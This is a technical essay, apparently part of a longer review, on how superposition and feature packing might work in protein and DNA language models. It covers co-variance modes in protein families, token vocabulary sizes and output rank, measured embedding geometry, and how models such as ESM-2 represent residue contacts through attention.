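These spectra suggest that compressing a family onto its leading components would keep information about ancestry but lose information about contacts. Cocco and colleagues tested the prediction about contacts on 15 families. They built one model from the 100 modes that contributed most to the fit, another from only high-variance modes and a third from only low-variance modes. The low-variance model predicted contacts almost as well as the first, while the high-variance model did much worse.

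For the trypsin inhibitors, 128 of the 1,060 modes still predicted contacts about as well as the complete set, and 96% of the 50 strongest predictions were correct. The omitted modes had eigenvalues near 1 and contributed almost nothing to the couplings. Predicting contacts therefore requires relatively few directions, but principal component analysis would discard most of them because they have low variance.

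The experiment supports the inference for linear compression of an alignment, but a protein language model differs in several ways. Its loss depends on the probabilities of hidden letters, not on how much variance it keeps. In Cocco and colleagues' approximate model, including a mode with eigenvalue *λ* raises the average log-likelihood of a sequence by

½(*λ* − 1 − ln *λ*)

For the trypsin inhibitors, this is about 9.4 for the largest mode and 0.7 for the smallest (own calculation). The largest mode has 230 times as much variance as the smallest but only 13 times as much effect on the fit. A likelihood loss would therefore give contact modes much more relative importance than a squared error would, though the leading modes would still rank first.

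The comparison is similar when a model predicts a hidden letter. Suppose that 90% of a family's members have the same letter pair at two positions and the other 10% have neither letter. If one of these letters makes up 5% of residues in the whole database, knowing the family's preference reduces the average loss in predicting whether that letter is present by 3.4 bits. Seeing the partner letter as well reduces it by another 0.47 bits (own calculation). A narrow model would therefore gain more from recognising the family than from using the contact, but the contact would still help.

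A model can also keep this kind of knowledge in its weights, which encode rules that apply to many inputs, without storing every low-variance mode in each layer's activations. In the example of the two cysteines, a readout that gives both positions the same value captures the rule that they occur together, but it cannot indicate which cysteine is missing in a protein that has only one. Alignments therefore show which relations a model has to learn, but not how many dimensions its activations need for them.

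The exceptions are good candidates for superposition because they are rare. Suppose exactly one of the two cysteines is present in 1% of a family's members, with either one equally likely to be missing. The difference between the two variables is then 0 in 99% of members and +1 or −1 in the rest, which gives a kurtosis of 100 (own calculation). By the threshold of Scherlis and colleagues, this difference could share dimensions with other features if it is useful enough to store. Principal component analysis would discard it because of its low variance, but a network with a nonlinear readout could keep it with little added error.

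### Applying the co-activation limits to families

When two features share one dimension, giving them opposite directions is better than merging them if their co-activation is below 4/7, for features whose active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, or below ⅓, for on/off features. These limits assume that the two features have equal densities. Suppose two on/off features hold throughout a protein and occur only in one family, and each member of the family has each feature with probability *c*, independently of the other. Their co-activation is *c* whatever the size of the family, because their joint density and their individual densities are all proportional to that size.

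The table applies the limits to some illustrative cases, with one residue as the input (own calculation).

| Pair of features | Co-activation | Best arrangement in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-wide features, each in 90% of one family | 0.9 | Merged under both limits |
| Protein-wide features, each in 50% of one family | 0.5 | Merged if on/off, opposite if evenly spread |
| Protein-wide features, each in 20% of one family | 0.2 | Opposite under both limits |
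| Two sites at different residues of one family | 0 | Opposite |
| Domain features of two unrelated families | 0 | Opposite |

Most features that define a family resemble the first row. Features that distinguish its branches can co-activate much less, and features of two separate branches exclude each other. A model could therefore represent what lysozymes and α-lactalbumins have in common with one direction, and what separates them with opposite directions.

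Site features such as "this residue is the catalytic glutamate of a lysozyme" and "this residue is the first cysteine of a lysozyme" occur in the same proteins but never at the same residue. If co-activation were counted per protein, it would be near 1, and the theory would predict that the features merge. The relevant count here is per residue, so the theory predicts opposite directions for them. But if a residue's vector also records which sites occur elsewhere in the protein, those records are protein-wide features and can merge.

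Domain features from unrelated families can't both be active at the same residue, even in a protein with several domains, because each residue lies in only one domain. But features that describe the whole protein could be. In a protein with a kinase domain and a second, unrelated domain, "this protein contains a kinase" and a similar feature for the other domain could both be active at every residue. If the two features are equally common, their co-activation exceeds ⅓ only when more than a third of the proteins with one domain also have the other.

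The rule needs adjustment when one feature is much broader than another. In most animals, every lysozyme residue belongs to a secreted protein, but most residues in secreted proteins are not from lysozymes. If the rarer of two on/off features is active only when the broader one is, storing them in opposite directions gives a higher loss than dropping the rarer one, because they cancel whenever the rarer one is active (own calculation). A layer with a single dimension would drop the rarer feature or partly merge it with the broader one, but a wider layer could store it in another direction.

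### Merging within families and packing across families

Protein data therefore lead to two competing predictions. Strong correlation within a family favors merging its protein-wide features, so the model stores fewer of them separately. This effect alone would make a protein model resemble principal component analysis. Exclusion between families favors reusing the same dimensions, which would let the model store separate features for far more families than it has dimensions.

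The order that Elhage and colleagues found suggests that width determines how much merging occurs. In 2012, Cocco and colleagues gave a figure of more than 14,000 domain families. For a rough calculation, suppose that each family has ten protein-wide on/off features, whose directions are perpendicular within a family and overlap at random between families. A residue from one family then activates ten features, while a threshold of ½ has to suppress false readings for about 140,000 others.

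In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, which has a width of 1,280, a typical false reading is √(10/1,280), or 0.09, and the expected number of readings above the threshold, out of 140,000, is about 0.001. In the smallest ESM-2 model, which has a width of 320, a typical false reading is 0.18 and about 330 exceed the threshold. If each family's ten features merged into three, the typical false reading in the smallest model would fall to 0.10 and false readings above the threshold would again be rare (own calculation). The smallest model would therefore gain much more from merging within families than the larger one.

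This estimate leaves out interference from letters, sites and other active features, and it treats all families as unrelated and equally important. Correlation, frequency and importance all affect which features get separate directions. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete mathematical account of when networks use correlations and when they filter interference.

The number of useful features within a family is also uncertain. Cocco and colleagues needed around 100 modes per family to predict contacts accurately in their experiments. If each of 14,000 families needed its own 100, the total would be 1.4 million. But the rule that two cysteines joined by a disulfide bond occur together applies to many families, so a model could learn it once and use it in all of them. Such sharing would reduce the number of features without merging different properties of the same protein.

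α-Lactalbumin offers a concrete case in which the predictions differ, because it has the lysozyme fold but does not cut cell walls. If a layer has merged "has the lysozyme fold" and "cuts cell walls" into one direction with equal weights, both features read ½ for α-lactalbumin. If it has stored them in perpendicular directions and packed them with features of other families, the fold reads 1 and the cutting reads 0, apart from small interference.

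## Small alphabets and the choice of tokens

A language model has to represent tokens as well as properties such as families and contacts. It turns each input token into a vector of width *m*, and at the output it compares its final vector with one stored vector per token to calculate each token's probability. A text model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and predict, is much larger than its width, so the token vectors have to overlap. A protein model needs tokens for only 20 amino acids, and a DNA model for as few as four nucleotides, so their token vectors need not overlap in a layer of width 1,280.

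### Tokens as features in text models

Liu and colleagues compared their toy model with real text models, which have this mismatch because more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had an output vector of clearly nonzero length, so by the toy model's criterion the networks stored every token. The average squared overlap between output vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with a rank exponent near 1.

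To connect overlap with the loss, Liu and colleagues considered a final vector that points exactly along the correct token's output vector. Other tokens whose vectors overlap with it receive some probability by mistake. If the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to the sum of their squares, so it should also fall as 1/*m*. The team measured the models' losses on four text datasets and fitted

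*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *L*₀

with the same *C* and *a* throughout and a separate *L*₀ for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Wider language models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth could contribute to the same exponent. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer, but not that they explain how loss depends on width in the rest of the network.

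For protein models, the argument already fails at the output layer. ESM-2 models range in width from 320 to 5,120, according to *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), and all of them predict the same 20 amino acids. Twenty output vectors can all be perpendicular at any of these widths, so interference between amino acids need not add to the loss. If the wider models predict better, the reason must be how they represent context.

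The output vectors of amino acids may still overlap. Liu and colleagues point out that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which pulls their vectors together. Isoleucine and valine are similar amino acids that often replace each other within a protein family, so their vectors may be close for the same reason. That overlap would come from similar use rather than a shortage of dimensions.

### The smallest possible overlap

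If *n* directions of length 1 lie in *m* dimensions, and *n* is at least *m*, some pair must overlap by at least

√((*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)))

in absolute size. If *n* is at most *m*, the directions can all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also give a limit for the total. The squared overlaps of one direction with all the others must add up to at least (*n* − *m*)/*m* on average. The table applies both limits to a layer of width 1,280 (own calculation).

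| Tokens | Vocabulary *n* | Largest overlap, at least | Sum of squared overlaps per token, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotides | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Amino acids | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA 6-mers | 4,096 | 0.023 | 2.2 |
| Text tokens | 50,000 | 0.028 | 38 |

The smallest possible value of the largest overlap is nearly the same for 6-mers and text, because it approaches 1/√*m* as the vocabulary grows. The sums differ much more, since a text token overlaps with twelve times as many others. At a width of 4,096, the 6-mers would fit without overlap, while the largest overlap between text tokens would still be at least 0.015.

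Even 50,000 overlapping vectors cause few errors at the input, because each position holds exactly one token and a threshold can remove the small false readings.

### How many directions the output needs

A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the model's final vector with the token's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A model therefore needs at most 19 independent output directions for 20 amino acids and at most three for four nucleotides.

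*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that a model's width limits the predictions it can express. Suppose a matrix contains the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of the model's score matrix cannot exceed its width, so if the width is less than the rank of the true matrix minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context. For amino acids, the true matrix has only 20 columns, so its rank is at most 20 however many contexts there are, and a final vector with 19 dimensions could express any set of predictions.

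In text models, this limit can affect performance. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) fitted new output layers of limited rank to frozen, trained language models. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. A narrow text model can still make any token its most likely prediction, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes, but it cannot produce every probability distribution over the vocabulary.

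A DNA model that predicts 6-mers could need up to 4,095 output directions, but the structure of the tokens may reduce this number. If the six letters were independent given the context, the log-probability of a 6-mer would be a sum of six terms, one per letter. Each letter needs three directions, so 18 would be enough. Allowing every pair of letters to interact adds 135 directions, and every group of three adds another 540, for a total of 693 (own calculation). A width of 1,024 would therefore be enough for exact predictions unless four or more letters interact. The 4,096 output vectors would overlap, but mostly because the tokens share letters. This resembles the linear superposition of correlated words that Prieto and colleagues found.

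The output also limits what training can teach the final vector directly. The loss at a position changes with the final vector *h* in the direction

Σₐ (*p*ₐ − *y*ₐ)*u*ₐ

where *p*ₐ is the predicted probability of letter *a*, *u*ₐ is its output vector, and *y*ₐ is 1 for the correct letter and 0 for the others. The factors *p*ₐ − *y*ₐ always add up to zero, so this direction lies in a space of at most 19 dimensions for amino acids and three for nucleotides (own calculation). If *h* has 1,280 dimensions, a feature stored entirely outside those 19 has no effect on the prediction. Some models apply a nonlinear step before the final comparison, and in those models *h* is the vector after that step.

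### Why context still needs many features

A nucleotide carries at most 2 bits of information, an amino acid 4.3, a 6-mer 12, and a text token from a vocabulary of 50,000 15.6. A model that reads single letters must therefore get nearly all its useful information by combining letters.

Text models seem to do some of this in their early layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons for compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. It proposes that early layers build a large "pseudo-vocabulary" of token combinations, and argues that these combinations are well suited to superposition. A protein model could do the same with strings of amino acids. There are 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible triples. A layer of width 1,280 has fewer dimensions than there are triples, and an average triple has a density of 1/8,000.

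But a layer does not need a feature for every triple, because it could record the three letters separately in 3 × 19 = 57 dimensions. A feature for a whole triple is useful when the effects of its letters don't simply add up. In DNA, the triples TAA, TAG and TGA end a protein, while TGG specifies the amino acid tryptophan. If each letter added a fixed amount to a "stop" score, and the first three triples had the same score, TGG would have that score too (own calculation). Giving TGG a different score from the three stop triples therefore requires a nonlinear combination of the letters.

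Recording each letter separately also takes more dimensions as the context grows. With 19 dimensions per residue, a layer of width 1,280 could record 67 residues without overlap. A DNA model needs three dimensions per letter, so a width of 256 could hold 85 letters and a width of 4,096 could hold 1,365 (own calculation). Superposition would help little here, because every recorded position adds an active feature, and Vompa's formula allows only 11 active features at a width of 1,280. To use a longer context, a model should summarise it in features that are rarely active, such as membership in a particular protein family. The number of possible summaries depends on the variety of sequences, not the size of the alphabet.

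These summaries affect a position's own prediction only through 19 numbers, so a layer could merge any features that change those numbers in the same way. This should happen near the output. It is less likely in middle layers, because later steps may combine two features differently and other positions can also use the information in the vector. In Evo 2, for example, the vector at one position can influence the predictions of all later letters.

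Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked beyond next-token predictions by building matrices from a model's scores for many prompts and many possible responses. For DNA, there are 4^*L* possible continuations of length *L*, so such a matrix could have a very high rank despite the small alphabet. But in a wide range of modern language models, they found that the matrices had approximately low rank. They could also generate a response to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

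If DNA models behave similarly, a moderate number of directions might capture most of what context contributes to their predictions. That would weaken the case for heavy packing of features in the middle layers. An approximately low rank doesn't rule out rare features, though, since leaving them out causes only a small average error.

### Single letters, 6-mers and learned pieces

DNA models differ in how they divide a sequence into tokens. Evo 2 and HyenaDNA read single nucleotides, as does Caduceus, a small model designed to treat both strands of DNA alike. The Nucleotide Transformer reads non-overlapping 6-mers. DNABERT-2 uses byte pair encoding, which starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. *DNA Language Models* (2026) reports that vocabularies from 256 to 32,768 tokens were candidates for DNABERT-2, and that 4,096 gave the best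 balance between performance and the amount of computation required.

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) gives the vocabularies of DNABERT-2 and the second version of the Nucleotide Transformer. The latter adds single letters to its 6-mers to cover leftover positions. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) gives HyenaDNA's width. For GROVER, another model with learned pieces, *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* gives the width, and *Hybrid Tokenization Strategy for DNA Language Model* (2025) obtained 601 tokens with the same 600 merging steps.

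| Model | Tokens | Vocabulary | Width | Must token vectors overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, about 7 billion parameters | Nucleotides | 4 | 4,096 | No |
| HyenaDNA | Nucleotides | 4 | 256 | No |
| GROVER | Learned pieces | about 600 | 768 | No |
| DNABERT-2 | Learned pieces | 4,096 | below 4,096 | Yes |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2, 500 million parameters | 6-mers | 4,107 | below 4,096 | Yes |

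The upper limits for the last two widths follow from the models' sizes (own calculation). A standard transformer layer of width *m* has about 12*m*² weights, or about 200 million at a width of 4,096. One such layer would exceed DNABERT-2's 117 million parameters, and the Nucleotide Transformer could have only two such layers. For a vocabulary of 4,096, the largest overlap between token vectors must be at least 0.033 at a width of 768 and at least 0.020 at 1,536. Caduceus has only four nucleotides to represent, so its token vectors need not overlap either.

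GROVER shows that using learned tokens doesn't necessarily create pressure to represent them in superposition. Its token vectors also reflect token frequency, length and the share of G and C, so some vectors probably overlap because their tokens are similar.

The choice of tokens also changes which features the early layers have to build. With non-overlapping 6-mers, a motif can start at any of six positions within a token, and each position splits it differently, so a model has to recognise all six versions to represent the motif as one feature. *The DNA dialect* also notes that fixed k-mers may not line up with codons, the triples that specify amino acids. *BarcodeBERT* (2023) points out that changing one letter affects only one k-mer token but can change how byte pair encoding, which learns its tokens from data, splits the surrounding sequence. With single-letter tokens, a motif looks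 the same wherever it starts, but the model has to assemble it from more tokens.

### Measured geometry

Hakim, Roy and Rahman (2025), in *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models*, estimated how many dimensions protein models use effectively. They studied Swiss-Prot sequences in three models of width 1,024: ProtBERT, ProtBERT-BFD and ProtXLNet. Their estimate is equivalent to

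(Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

where each *λ* is the variance along one principal direction (own calculation). It equals the width if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction holds all of it. For vectors averaged over a whole protein, the result was between 3 and 6. For individual residues, Hakim and colleagues measured each amino acid separately and found about 14 effective dimensions on average. Because the letter was the same within each measurement, the variation must come from its context.

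A layer with 14 effective dimensions can represent more than 14 features, because the measure mostly reflects a few directions with high variance and can miss many rare features. Suppose 14 directions have variance 1 and the other 1,010 each have variance 0.001, about what a feature with a density of 0.001 would produce at strength 1. The formula gives 16 effective dimensions, even though the layer uses all 1,024 (own calculation).

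*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* gives an example of such a direction in ESM C, a newer protein model with a width of 1,152 in the version studied. The direction accounted for 30% of the variance among bacterial proteins and correlated strongly (0.87) with how poorly the model reconstructed hidden letters. A 30% share limits the effective dimension to about 11, however the remaining variance is spread across the other 1,151 directions (own calculation).

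Raju (2026) measured how far DNA models' embeddings move when one letter changes in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*. He altered a 2,000-letter region of the human gene BRCA1 one letter at a time, producing 122 sequences. The average shift per change, measured by the angle between vectors, was about 0.003 in DNABERT-2 and the Nucleotide Transformer, 0.000001 in Evo 2 and 0.0000001 in Caduceus.

Raju attributes the gap to tokenisation, but says this comparison is not a controlled test. The two models with larger tokens are standard transformers, while Evo 2 and Caduceus have different architectures. If a model averages its token vectors, replacing one 6-mer changes a share of the tokens six times as large as replacing one letter does. If the distance grows with the square of the change, this would explain a factor of about 36, far less than the observed 2,600 or more (own calculation). The result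 therefore cannot show how tokens affect packing.

Another of Raju's experiments suggests that Evo 2's averaged vectors mostly reflect short k-mers. He compared the distances between sequences with the distances between their reverse complements, the same DNA read from the opposite strand. They agreed well for real DNA (0.88) but poorly for random DNA (0.14). When he shuffled real sequences but kept each one's two-letter counts, the agreement was 97% of the way from the random value to the real one. Averaging over many positions would hide rare features, so these vectors could come from a layer with or without heavy packing.

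### A prediction for each layer

The letters should take up at most 20 dimensions in the input layer of ESM-2, Evo 2 or HyenaDNA, so they don't need superposition there. In DNABERT-2 and the Nucleotide Transformer, the token vectors must overlap even in the input layer, but they should be easy to tell apart because only one token is active at each position.

In single-letter models, superposition should begin in the early layers, which combine letters into more strings and motifs than there are dimensions. Models with larger tokens receive some of these strings as single tokens, so their early layers should contain more features that join pieces across token boundaries.

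The middle layers should have the most packing because they hold the most context features. Differences between models in these layers should depend more on width and training data than on the alphabet. If HyenaDNA learns as many useful features as wider models do, its width of 256 gives it the strongest pressure to pack them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) examines the third layer of a HyenaDNA model, where context features could already be present.

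Near the output of a single-letter model, features with similar effects on the predicted letter should increasingly merge. The last layer may still hold many more than 19 directions, because each transformer layer adds its result to the existing vector, and earlier features remain unless a later layer removes them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar excess in TabPFNv2, a network that classifies rows of data tables. The average effective rank of its final layer was about 22 with two or three classes, which need at most two output directions, and about 32 with four or more.

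In ESM-2 and Evo 2, packing should therefore increase from the input to the middle layers and become much less useful near the output. DNABERT-2 and the Nucleotide Transformer should keep more useful directions in their last layers because they have to distinguish about 4,100 tokens, compared with 20 for ESM-2 and four for Evo 2.

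## Contacts between distant positions

The features counted so far each describe a single position, such as "this residue is a cysteine", whereas a contact relates two positions. In hen lysozyme, residues 6 and 127 form a disulfide bond, but the protein has eight cysteines, so knowing that residue 6 is a cysteine does not show which other cysteine it bonds with. The toy model contains no such relations. It has one vector per input, whereas a protein model computes 129 vectors for lysozyme, one per residue, and moves information between them. How contacts affect superposition depends on what the model has to store in each vector.

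### Pairs in a protein of 300 residues

A protein of 300 residues has 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs of residues. In the dataset of *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), 1.3% of all pairs were in contact. At that rate, the protein would have about 583 contacts, or about four per residue (own calculation). The share of pairs in contact falls as proteins get longer, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neighbors a residue can touch. Each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 possible letter combinations, so a table of every combination would have 17.9 million entries for the whole protein and about 233,000 for the contacts alone.

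A model could give each relation its own direction. If one vector had to hold the whole contact map, 583 of 44,850 features would be active at once, and Vompa's formula would require a width of about 75,000 for an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The width can be much smaller if each residue's vector lists only that residue's partners. With four partners among the 1,024 positions that ESM-2 can read, the formula gives a width of 391 (own calculation), which is about 30% of the width of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and more than the full width of the smallest ESM-2.

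Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, offers a way to avoid these lists. Each attention head multiplies the vector *h*ᵢ at position *i* by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vector *h*ⱼ at position *j* by another to get a key. Apart from a scaling factor, the score for the pair is

*s*ᵢⱼ = (*W*_Q *h*ᵢ) · (*W*_K *h*ⱼ)

The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives a weighted average of information from the other positions. The model can then represent a contact as a large weight between two positions, without a direction for that pair.

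The model must still determine which positions to link. It could store rules about pairs of motifs, such as "a segment like this one usually touches a segment like that one". The weights would contain these rules, and the vectors would only have to identify the motifs. Attention could then apply a rule whenever both of its motifs occur in a protein.

### Contacts in attention maps

*BERTology Meets Biology* compared the attention of five protein models, trained only on sequences, with known protein structures. The best-matching head in each model directed between 44.5% and 63.2% of its attention to residues in contact. Picking the best of many heads biases these figures upward, but even the lowest is 34 times the background rate of 1.3%.

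In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) recounts that Rao and colleagues (2021) combined many attention heads of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, to predict contacts. They fitted a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which left about 102 of the 660 heads with nonzero weights. Researchers usually score such predictions by taking the *L*/2 highest-scoring pairs in a protein of length *L*, excluding pairs that are close together in the sequence, and calculating the fraction that are real contacts. The regression's precision was 53%, and a plain average of its ten best heads did better.

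Thorstenson found that ten proteins with known structures are enough to choose such heads in ESM-2. He tested the 650-million-parameter model on 29 proteins that were newer than its training data and had no close relatives in a current version of the database. Averaging ten heads gave 46% precision, compared with 40% for a single head. Contact information is therefore concentrated in a small share of the heads, but in more than one.

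The results from ESM-2 may hold only for bidirectional models. In ProGen2, a protein model that reads from left to right, the best attention head had a precision of 19%, compared with 68% for ESM-2 on the same benchmark. Thorstenson cautions that the models differ in other ways too. The ESM-2 results may not apply to Evo 2, which also reads from left to right and combines attention with convolutions, learned filters that mix information across positions.

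### How much sequence ESM-2 needs

Attention maps show which positions a model links, but not what information it uses to link them. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compared three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts contacts: it has learned the physics of folding, it stores a separate set of correlations for each protein family, or it stores correlations between pairs of motifs that different families can share.

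Physics was the least likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 shortened proteins, each missing part of a folded domain. One version of myoglobin, for example, lacks two helices, which exposes water-avoiding residues, so it probably cannot keep the usual fold. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, still placed the remaining residues almost exactly where they are in complete myoglobin. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, did the same. The team had no experimental structures of the shortened proteins, so their argument depends on how implausible the predictions look.

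To distinguish between the other two explanations, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch each other. They then revealed the residues next to the segments, a few at a time, until a contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention maps found the contact again.

| Distance between segment centers | Segment pairs tested | Residues revealed beside each segment for half of the pairs to recover | Recovered pairs with a sudden jump |
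|---|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | about 16 | 82% |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 30 | 64% |

Revealing neighboring residues was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing the same number at random positions. If ESM-2 had to identify the protein family first, scattered residues should have worked about as well. The result favors the motif-pair explanation, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough segment could also identify the family.

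The last column counts pairs whose recovery score, which is near 1 for full recovery, rose by more than 0.5 when a single residue was added. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, the contact between two helices 196 positions apart was not recovered with 13 residues revealed on each side but was fully recovered with 14. A rare feature read through a threshold would produce this kind of jump, because an incomplete motif would have no effect. But the contact predictor is nonlinear and could have made a more gradual change look abrupt.

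Zhang and colleagues also measured contacts without training a predictor. They changed each residue to every other amino acid and recorded how the model's scores for all amino acids changed at all other positions. This gives a 20 × 20 table for every pair of positions, like the couplings from direct coupling analysis. Across 1,431 proteins, the tables from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 predicted contacts with 80% precision, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted to each family's alignment.

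This accuracy depends heavily on whether the model is familiar with the proteins. When Thorstenson applied the same method to the 650-million-parameter model, precision was 73% on a sample of Zhang and colleagues' proteins but 37% on his 29 newer ones. He treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, since the newer proteins may also be harder. The drop is consistent with the model recalling stored patterns.

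### Replacing the letters

If ESM-2 stores motifs, its predictions should depend on the particular amino acids in them. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by swapping the 20 amino acids for one another according to a fixed rule, for example changing every leucine to a lysine. Direct coupling analysis finds the same contacts in an alignment before and after such a swap, because the correlations between columns don't change.

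The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model kept 1.5% of its original contact predictions, averaged over nine proteins, after a random swap of all 20 amino acid letters. When Batra and Keluskar swapped letters only within groups of similar amino acids, such as lysine with arginine, it kept 66%. The number of changed positions does not explain the difference. In cytochrome c, swaps within groups changed 76 of 104 residues and left 70% of the predictions intact, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions left about 1%.

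Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models match patterns of letters instead of computing correlations. For ESM-2, the test cannot distinguish between the use of motif pairs and the use of stored family correlations. ESM-2 sees only one sequence and its weights stay fixed, so even a model with a perfect table of correlations for each family would fail if it could no longer recognise the family. MSA Transformer kept only 15% of its predictions, which is more informative because that model reads a whole alignment and could in principle compute the correlations from it.

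The tolerance for similar letters affects how many features a model needs, because a motif feature that accepts either lysine or arginine at a position can cover many exact strings. This tolerance varies. For protein G, a small bacterial protein, only 7% of the predictions remained even when letters were swapped only within groups of similar letters.

### Positions and copying

To link position 6 to position 127, a model must distinguish each from every other position. As with tokens, only one position is active in each vector, so the positions' directions can overlap. Vompa's formula gives a width of 98 for 1,024 positions (own calculation), whereas perpendicular directions would take up 1,024 dimensions, most of a layer of width 1,280.

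ESM-2 needs even less space in its vectors to represent distances, because it uses rotary position encoding. The model rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score between them depends on how far apart they are. A head can then attend 121 positions ahead without the layer's vectors having a direction for "position 127".

Distance alone cannot locate a partner that can be anywhere, as with repeated sequences. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, showed that ESM-2 handles these by copying. When they attached a second copy of a protein domain to the first, the model predicted every hidden letter with near certainty, even for random sequences and in the smallest ESM-2. Hiding the corresponding letter in the second copy made the prediction uncertain again,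 while hiding a different letter did not. Changing the corresponding letter usually changed the prediction to match.

The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model matched copies of random 10-residue strings separated by hundreds of unrelated residues. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, such strings, so the model cannot have a direction for each. It could record the ten letters separately in 190 dimensions, or less exactly in fewer, and attention could then compare the records (own calculation). The experiment therefore shows that attention can link two positions without a stored feature for the pair or even for the string.

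Copying alone cannot find most contacts, since residues that touch usually have different surroundings. RNA hairpins are closer to contacts, because the strand folds back and pairs with itself where one stretch is the reversed complement of another, with A opposite U and C opposite G. Kantroo and colleagues found that RiNALMo, an RNA model with 650 million parameters, became almost certain of the letters in random sequences followed by their reversed complements. The 33.5-million-parameter version became only somewhat more certain. Neither version used copies that were only reversed or only complemented, which have no special role in RNA folding, to predict the letters. The model had therefore learned from its training data a specific rule for linking positions.

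Other architectures copy repeats less reliably. CARP, a convolutional protein model, copied with near certainty only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues. LC-PLM, which passes information along the sequence through a running state, never copied with full certainty, even with 32 copies of a unit of five to nine residues. A model without attention may have to store more of the sequence in its vectors, so their limited width would constrain it more.

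### Contacts in sparse autoencoders

If a model stored contacts as features in its vectors, a sparse autoencoder might find them. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 20,480 latents on layer 36 of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and repeated Zhang and colleagues' contact test on 50 proteins. Precision on individual proteins stayed close to the original model's and was consistently higher than the smallest ESM-2's.

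This does not show that any latent represents a contact. Layer 36 is the model's last, so attention has already moved information between positions. The contact test measures only changes in the predicted letters, so a reconstruction that preserves those predictions will pass. The output layer has at most 19 useful directions for amino acids, so the reconstruction could pass without preserving most of layer 36's features.

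In a second, more demanding test, Parsan and colleagues gave ESMFold only the layer 36 activations and compared its structures with experimental ones. The average error was 2.9 ångströms with the original activations and 3.2 with the reconstruction, compared with 15.1 when they removed all of ESM-2's activations. Between 8 and 32 active latents per residue were enough for reasonable structures. The test covered 17 of 34 target proteins, because the team left out long proteins and those that ESMFold had already predicted badly.

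The vectors in the last layer therefore contain enough information for another network to predict the fold. However, ESMFold has its own large trained network that turns single-residue vectors into relations between residues. It could, for example, infer a contact from features that mark one position as part of the third strand of a domain and another as part of the fourth. The small number of active latents is easier to explain this way than if each residue also had a separate latent for every partner.

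### Storing relations and computing with them

Once attention has brought a partner's letter into a residue's vector, the next layers can combine it with what is already there. The simplest nonlinear combination is an AND, a feature that is active only when two others are, but not every contact requires one. If a model has detected that two positions form a disulfide bond, a fixed 20 × 20 table in its weights can convert the partner's letter into scores for the hidden letter. The partner's letter takes up 19 dimensions, and the 400 letter pairs don't need their own directions. The model needs ANDs when the right table depends on the kind of contact, because a lysine in a charged pair on the surface predicts different partner letters than a lysine in the protein's core.

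Computing many ANDs requires more width than storing their results. Shi and colleagues describe a proof of this by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. A layer can store *d′* on/off features in a width proportional to log *d′* if only a few are active at once. But if a network design must be able to compute any chosen list of *d′* ANDs in any order, the weights must encode that order. There are *d′*! orders, so encoding one takes about *d′* log *d′* bits. A layer of width *m* has about *m*² weights, so the width must be at least proportional to √(*d′* log *d′*). For a width of 1,280, this limits the network to roughly 230,000 ANDs, ignoring constant factors (own calculation).

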